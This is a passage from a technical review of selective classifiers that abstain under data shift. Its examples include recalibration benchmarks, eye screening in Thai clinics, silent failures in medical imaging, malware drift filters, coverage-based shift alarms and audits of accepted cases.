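*SHIFT-JEV*, from October 2026, builds recalibration into the system. Like the question-answering calibrator, it trains a second model to predict errors from signals such as the highest probability, the gap to the runner-up and the number of options. The number of options matters because the same top probability can mean different things with 4 options and with 77. Two extra data sets, not used in the tests, represent future changes. The smaller of two models exceeded a 10% error target in 15 of 27 tests with the softmax score and in 5 with a learned score. The threshold was chosen the same way for both scores.

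When labelled data from a new source arrive, the system fine-tunes the model on 300 examples and keeps the update only if accuracy on separate examples improves significantly and performance on earlier data doesn't fall too far. It then uses 160 more labelled examples to set a threshold for the new source. The table shows coverage and selective risk after a series of such changes, in one training run for each model. The target risk was again 10%.

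| Test data | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Qwen3-0.6B: risk | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Qwen3-4B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 64.5% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| CLINC, half out of scope | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
| Banking requests, 77 types | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Financial tweets, 20 topics | 1.2% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |

Recalibration worked well on CLINC, where neither model had answered anything at the original threshold. On the banking requests, it restored no coverage. The smaller model's 40% error rate on financial tweets comes from only five answers, two of them wrong, but the larger model also got 6 of 22 wrong. The smaller model also missed the target on its original tasks. A batch of 160 labels is therefore enough for some changes, but not reliably enough for all of them.

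### Questions that have no answer

A system may abstain because the model would answer wrongly or because the supplied material doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a passage gives the year a hospital opened but doesn't name its architect. A model that is likely to misread the year should abstain when asked for it, although a better model could answer. Any model should abstain when asked for the architect, because the passage doesn't give the name.

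Kamath and colleagues tested whether methods for handling unfamiliar questions also help with unanswerable ones, and vice versa. They used SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, and treated every question below a confidence threshold as unanswerable. The calibrator scored 54.0% and softmax 53.1%, while a baseline that always gives the most common response scored 48.9%. Training the question-answering model on unanswerable questions hardly improved how well it ranked its answers to unfamiliar questions by confidence. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 look much like ordinary ones, so signs of unfamiliarity do little to identify them.

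One solution is to let the model output "no answer" when the passage doesn't contain one. But this output can be wrong, and its consequences differ from those of an abstention. Someone who reads that a contract contains no termination clause may stop looking for one, whereas if the system abstains, a lawyer checks the contract. If a system can do both, a false "no answer" should count as an error, and the system should output "no answer" only when its confidence is high enough.

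The correct answer to a question may also be missing from the list of options, as with out-of-scope requests in CLINC. When *SHIFT-JEV* removed the correct option from ordinary questions, the full system abstained on only about 40% of them with either model. For the larger model, the figure ranged from 14% to 72% across three training runs, so the average is a poor guide to how often any one deployment would abstain.

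### Do larger models reduce the problem?

Larger models usually make fewer mistakes on changed data, so they can answer more questions at the same error target. It is less clear whether an old threshold is more reliable with a larger model. *SHIFT-JEV* compares two fine-tuned models from the same family, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. All figures are for changed data.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion |
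|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 80% |
| AURC of the softmax score, times 100 | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Tests above the 10% target, softmax score | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Tests above the 10% target, learned score | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Tests above the 10% target, full system | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| Abstentions when the correct option is missing, learned score | 36% | 17% |

The larger model is much more accurate, has a far lower AURC, and exceeds the target less often with the softmax score. But the full system does slightly worse with the larger model, and the learned score abstains less than half as often when no option is correct. The 27 tests reuse the same questions across three training runs, so small differences between the counts mean little.

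The fine-tuning experiments by Shihab and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. With the old thresholds, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell by an average of 25 points for Llama-3 8B and 18 points for the 1-billion-parameter version, although the larger model lost less accuracy. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models produce more sharply peaked probabilities, so a small update can change the scores a lot without changing the predicted answer. But in Pythia, the only other family they tested in two sizes, the share fell more for the smaller model (21 points) than for the larger one (18 points).

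Neither comparison includes a model with more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Yao and colleagues measured language gaps in three commercial systems, so current products still have the problem, but their results don't show whether it shrinks as models get larger.

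## What happens in use: clinics, malware filters and monitoring

Benchmarks come with correct labels, so researchers can measure both coverage and errors. In daily use, a clinic sees only its coverage. Staff soon notice the extra work if a change in the data makes the classifier abstain more often, but if the change makes more of the released answers wrong, they don't notice until somebody checks those answers.

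### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's software detected retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

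Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's diagnostic software at 11 Thai clinics. Google had trained the software on high-quality images and designed it to reject any image below a certain quality. This check is separate from the classifier's confidence in a diagnosis, but like a confidence threshold, it leaves some images without a diagnosis. The nurses often worked in poor light and scanned dozens of patients an hour, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images.

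Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought the eye looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. The internet connection caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse recalled screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

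The software may have been right to abstain, because blurs and dark areas can hide the parts of the eye needed for a definite result, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* notes that about half of patients with poor images have significant eye disease, so a clinic can't assume they are healthy. In the same study, the share of images that human readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%, so even experts disagree on where to set the threshold.

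The share of ungradable images also depends on who takes them. MDedge reports a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% of those from specialty clinics, which had a trained photographer.

Google's team responded by having eye specialists review each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records and decide whether the patient needed to travel. This made each abstention less of a burden on the patient, though it didn't raise the software's coverage.

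In a later trial, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*) also measured the software's accuracy, following 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The software caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for those specialists, and raised about as many false alarms. Of all patients, 31.5% received a referral, but that figure includes referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it is not the abstention rate.

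In a comment on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) argue that its practical benefits, such as less work for human graders, are "implied but unproven". They add that a correct referral doesn't help a patient who has no access to a specialist. An abstention doesn't help such a patient either.

### Confident mistakes on medical images

The Thai nurses knew about every photograph that the software rejected, but staff don't see the errors that a classifier makes with a high confidence score. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) studies these errors, which it calls "silent failures".

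They compared nine confidence scores on four tasks. To imitate deployment, they held back the images from certain hospitals, laboratory batches or types of lesion during training. They also tested on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. The table shows the AURC of the softmax score, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Matching data | Corrupted images | New sites or batches | Unseen types of lesion |
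|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

For skin lesions, selective risk averaged over all coverage levels is about 0.5% on matching data and 0.8% on images from new hospitals. On lesion types missing from the training data, it is 49.3%, about the same as a coin toss. A trial at a new hospital with the usual mix of lesions could therefore have missed this weakness.

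The labels "benign" and "malignant" still apply to the unseen lesions, so this is covariate shift. The unseen benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. These features strongly indicated the wrong class, and changing the score hardly helped. The best of the nine scores lowered the AURC only to 45.5.

As in FD-Shifts, none of the previously published methods beat softmax across the whole range of changes, although averaging it over several dropout runs helped slightly on most tasks. Good results at one hospital also did not reliably predict good results at another. One method did best on new skin images from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York but did poorly on those from a hospital in Barcelona.

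Bungert and colleagues conclude that current systems are not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use. Their AURC figures support caution, but a clinic cannot tell from an AURC how many silent failures it would have at its own threshold.

### Malware filters that expect change

Developers of malware filters could not ignore changing data for long, because malware authors alter their programs to evade detection. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, designed a system to warn that a filter was ageing before its performance began to fall. It works in four steps:

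1. Choose a measure of how poorly an app fits a class. Some filters separate harmless from malicious apps with a flat boundary, and an app fits its predicted class poorly if it lies close to that boundary.
2. Calculate this measure for each labelled app from the training period, using a classifier trained without that app.
3. When a new app arrives, let the filter label it. Then find the share of known apps of that class that fit at least as poorly. This share is called the "credibility".
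4. If the credibility is below a threshold set for that class, reject the label and quarantine the app for an analyst.

Suppose the filter labels a new app malicious, and only 30 of 1,000 known malicious apps are at least as close to the decision boundary. The app's credibility is 3%, so a filter with a 10% threshold would quarantine it. If malware had not changed, about 10% of malicious apps would fall below that threshold, so a growing share is a warning that malware may have changed.

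Step 2 requires training a new classifier for every labelled app. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Transcendent, their successor to Transcend, offers faster versions. One uses a single held-out calibration set and took 11.5 hours. Another divides the data into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each without one of the parts. It accepts a label only if the label passes more than half of the ten comparisons, and it took about 36 hours.

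Barbero and colleagues also found that the 2017 evaluation had been too easy. It combined two collections of apps, and the training and test malware differed far more than ordinary change over time would explain. For their own test, they used about 259,000 Android apps. They trained and calibrated the filter on apps from 2014, aimed to reject fewer than 15%, and tested it month by month until the end of 2018.

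The table shows the average F1 score over those 48 months. F1 combines the share of malware the filter catches with the share of its malware labels that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1.

| Version | No rejection | Accepted apps, credibility threshold | Accepted apps, probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the original | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Single calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
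| Vote among ten classifiers | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Without rejection, the filter became worse than random guessing in under a year, but with credibility thresholds, the first two versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years. The rejection rate started close to its planned level and rose every year, with an average of about 26 apps rejected a day. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day, which is well above that number.

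Barbero and colleagues go too far when they infer that two versions of the filter would have mislabelled every app they rejected, because those apps had an F1 score of zero. F1 ignores harmless apps that the filter correctly labels harmless. At 26 a day for four years, the filter rejected more than 38,000 apps, but the entire collection contained only 26,387 malicious ones. At least 30% of the rejected apps must therefore have been harmless, and the F1 score doesn't show how many of those the filter would have labelled correctly.

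Barbero and colleagues also attribute the large advantage over probability thresholds to the calculation of credibility. But credibility ranks the apps in each predicted class in the same order as distance from the boundary does, when that distance is the measure and there is a single calibration set. The usual ways of converting distance into a probability also preserve that order. The gap between 0.76 and 0.39 is therefore more likely to come from better-placed thresholds than from a better ranking.

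Another method in the comparison rejected a fixed 15% of each month's apps. Its F1 scores for accepted and rejected apps were similar, so it did not separate reliable labels from unreliable ones. With a fixed rejection rate, analysts also receive the same share of apps however much the malware changes, so they lose a useful warning of that change.

Later malware systems often use a separate neural network to detect drift. Some reject the apps it flags, while others send them to analysts to label, then retrain the filter on those labels. The detector is also a model, so attackers can try to fool both it and the filter.

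### Turning coverage into an alarm

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, turn falling coverage into a statistical test that needs no labels from deployment. The detector works as follows:

1. Choose ten coverage levels, evenly spaced from 10% to just below 100%.
2. For each level, use source data to find a threshold and a lower bound on the coverage at that threshold. The search is the same as in SGR, but it counts accepted inputs instead of errors.
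3. In use, collect the most recent inputs in a "window" and measure their coverage at each of the ten thresholds.
4. Average the amounts by which coverage falls short of the bounds, and sound the alarm if a t-test finds the average significantly above zero.

If $b_j$ is the bound at threshold $j$ and $\hat c_j$ is the window's coverage there, the average shortfall is

$$V = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \max(0,\; b_j - \hat c_j).$$

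A monitor that checks coverage at only one threshold can miss a change in the data. When researchers gave an ImageNet classifier 1,000 photographs from other classes, coverage at the 90% level stayed above its bound, but coverage at lower levels fell short, most of all at around 40%.

For a ResNet-50 network, the detector gave a random window of changed images a higher alarm score than a random window of unchanged ones 78% of the time with ten images per window, 88% with 20 and 95% with 50. The changes included noise, rotation, new classes and alterations meant to deceive the network. Because the detector stores only the ten thresholds and their bounds, a check took about half a millisecond with a million source images, compared with 95 seconds for the strongest competing method.

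The bounds do not determine the false alarm rate, because they apply to coverage over the whole source distribution. With 49,000 source images, they are within about a percentage point of that coverage, so coverage in a window of 50 unchanged images will often fall below them by chance. The t-test is meant to allow for this, but it treats the ten results for each image as if they were independent. An operator should therefore run the detector on windows known to be unchanged and use the results to set the alarm level.

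The larger limitation is that the alarm responds only to falling coverage. The table shows how it would respond to several changes in mammography.

| Change | Coverage | Selective risk | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner lowers every score equally | falls | usually falls | yes |
| New scanner raises every score equally | rises | usually rises | no |
| Authority revises the grading rules | unchanged | rises | no |
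| New-class inputs score as high as familiar ones | unchanged | rises | no |
| Cancer becomes twice as common | almost unchanged | doubles | unlikely |

The last row follows from the German screening results. Cancer is so rare that doubling its rate would lower coverage only from 56.7% to 56.4%. Reliably detecting that drop would take more than 100,000 scans.

Adding upper bounds on coverage would catch the scanner that raises every score, but not the revised grading rules, which leave every score unchanged.

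Clinics also monitor quantities they can measure without a final diagnosis. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 screening sites in London. Researchers tracked how many women the system would recall for further tests and adjusted its thresholds to suit local conditions. This can compensate for scores that are too high or too low at a particular site, but a system can recall the usual number of women and still choose the wrong ones.

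### When only deferred cases get labels

Measuring selective risk requires correct labels for accepted cases, which a selective classifier is supposed to spare people from checking. Doctors read the deferred cases, so a hospital collects plenty of labels for them.

These labels can be badly misleading. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 scans a month, answers 8,000 and defers 2,000, of which it would have mislabelled 400. After an update to the scanner's software, errors among the answered scans rise from 160 to 480, but the figures for deferred scans stay the same. The hospital's records show a 20% error rate both before and after the update, although three times as many wrong answers are reaching patients.

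Retraining on such records can also introduce errors. If German radiologists had read only the scans that the software did not tag as normal, about 1.4% of the labelled scans would have shown cancer, compared with 0.6% of all scans. A model trained on those labels alone would learn a cancer rate more than twice the true one. This problem did not arise in the study because radiologists still read every scan.

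Using the classifier's own predictions as the missing labels is risky too. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a malware filter that updates itself this way. Its performance held steady for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months, as wrong predictions became training labels and led to more wrong predictions.

*Beyond the Training Distribution*, from June 2026, examines missing labels and covariate shift together. It uses records of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions at American hospitals. In one example, a model trained at one hospital predicts whether a blood test will show signs of heart trouble, but the result exists only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The aim is to estimate the model's error rate at another hospital before anyone uses it there.

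Let $D$ be 1 if a source patient has a label and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi(x)$ be the chance that a patient with features $x$ gets one. With the density ratio $w(x)$ and the loss $\ell$ as before, the error rate at the new hospital is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[w(X)\,\frac{D}{\pi(X)}\,\ell\right].$$

If doctors test one in five patients of a given kind, each tested patient counts five times. The paper's estimator combines both kinds of weight with a model that predicts each patient's loss, which reduces the effect of errors in the weights.

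In tests with real patient features but simulated outcomes, this estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals with a different mix of patients. Methods that corrected only for missing labels or only for covariate shift could be quite inaccurate. On real outcomes, the uncorrected error estimate for the heart test was significantly lower than the corrected one at two of the three hospitals. These real cases can't show which estimate was closer to the truth, because nobody knows the results of tests that doctors never ordered.

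The formula works only if every kind of patient has some chance of getting a label. A hospital that labels only deferred cases breaks this condition, because $\pi(x)$ is zero for every accepted case, and no weighting can correct for that, however many deferred cases the doctors read. The chance of a label must also depend only on recorded features. If doctors order a test because a patient looks ill but don't record that, the estimate will still be biased.

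### Auditing accepted cases

If accepted cases have no chance of being labeled, a hospital can fix this by picking some at random and asking a doctor to label them. The doctor should not see the software's answer first, because it might influence the label.

Suppose the software answers 8,000 scans a month and normally gets 2% of them wrong. Each month, doctors check 300 of the answered scans, fewer than 4%, and the hospital investigates if they find 11 or more errors. At the usual error rate, they find six errors on average, and 11 or more in about 4% of months. If the error rate rises to 5%, they find 15 on average, and 11 or more in 89% of months.

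Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 3%, the same audit triggers an alarm in 29% of months. Priye and colleagues' monitor was similarly slow to detect a mild conditional shift.

The hospital can use its doctors' time more efficiently by auditing some cases more often than others. For example, it could check 10% of accepted scans with scores near the threshold and 2% of the rest, then count each error found in the first group as 10 errors and each error found in the second as 50. This is the same weighting by $1/\pi(x)$ as before. Auditing this way gives a more precise estimate if most errors have scores near the threshold. But if the shift causes very confident errors, like those on the unfamiliar skin lesions, the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted cases and becomes less reliable. The hospital should still audit some of the highest-scoring scans,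 because nothing else in its records would reveal those errors.

Random audits help little when errors are very rare. In the German programme, an audit would find one missed cancer in about 5,800 scans tagged normal, so detecting even a doubling of the risk would take tens of thousands of checks. A screening programme therefore also needs to track which women with a normal result later develop cancer, although this evidence comes months or years after the software classifies the scan.
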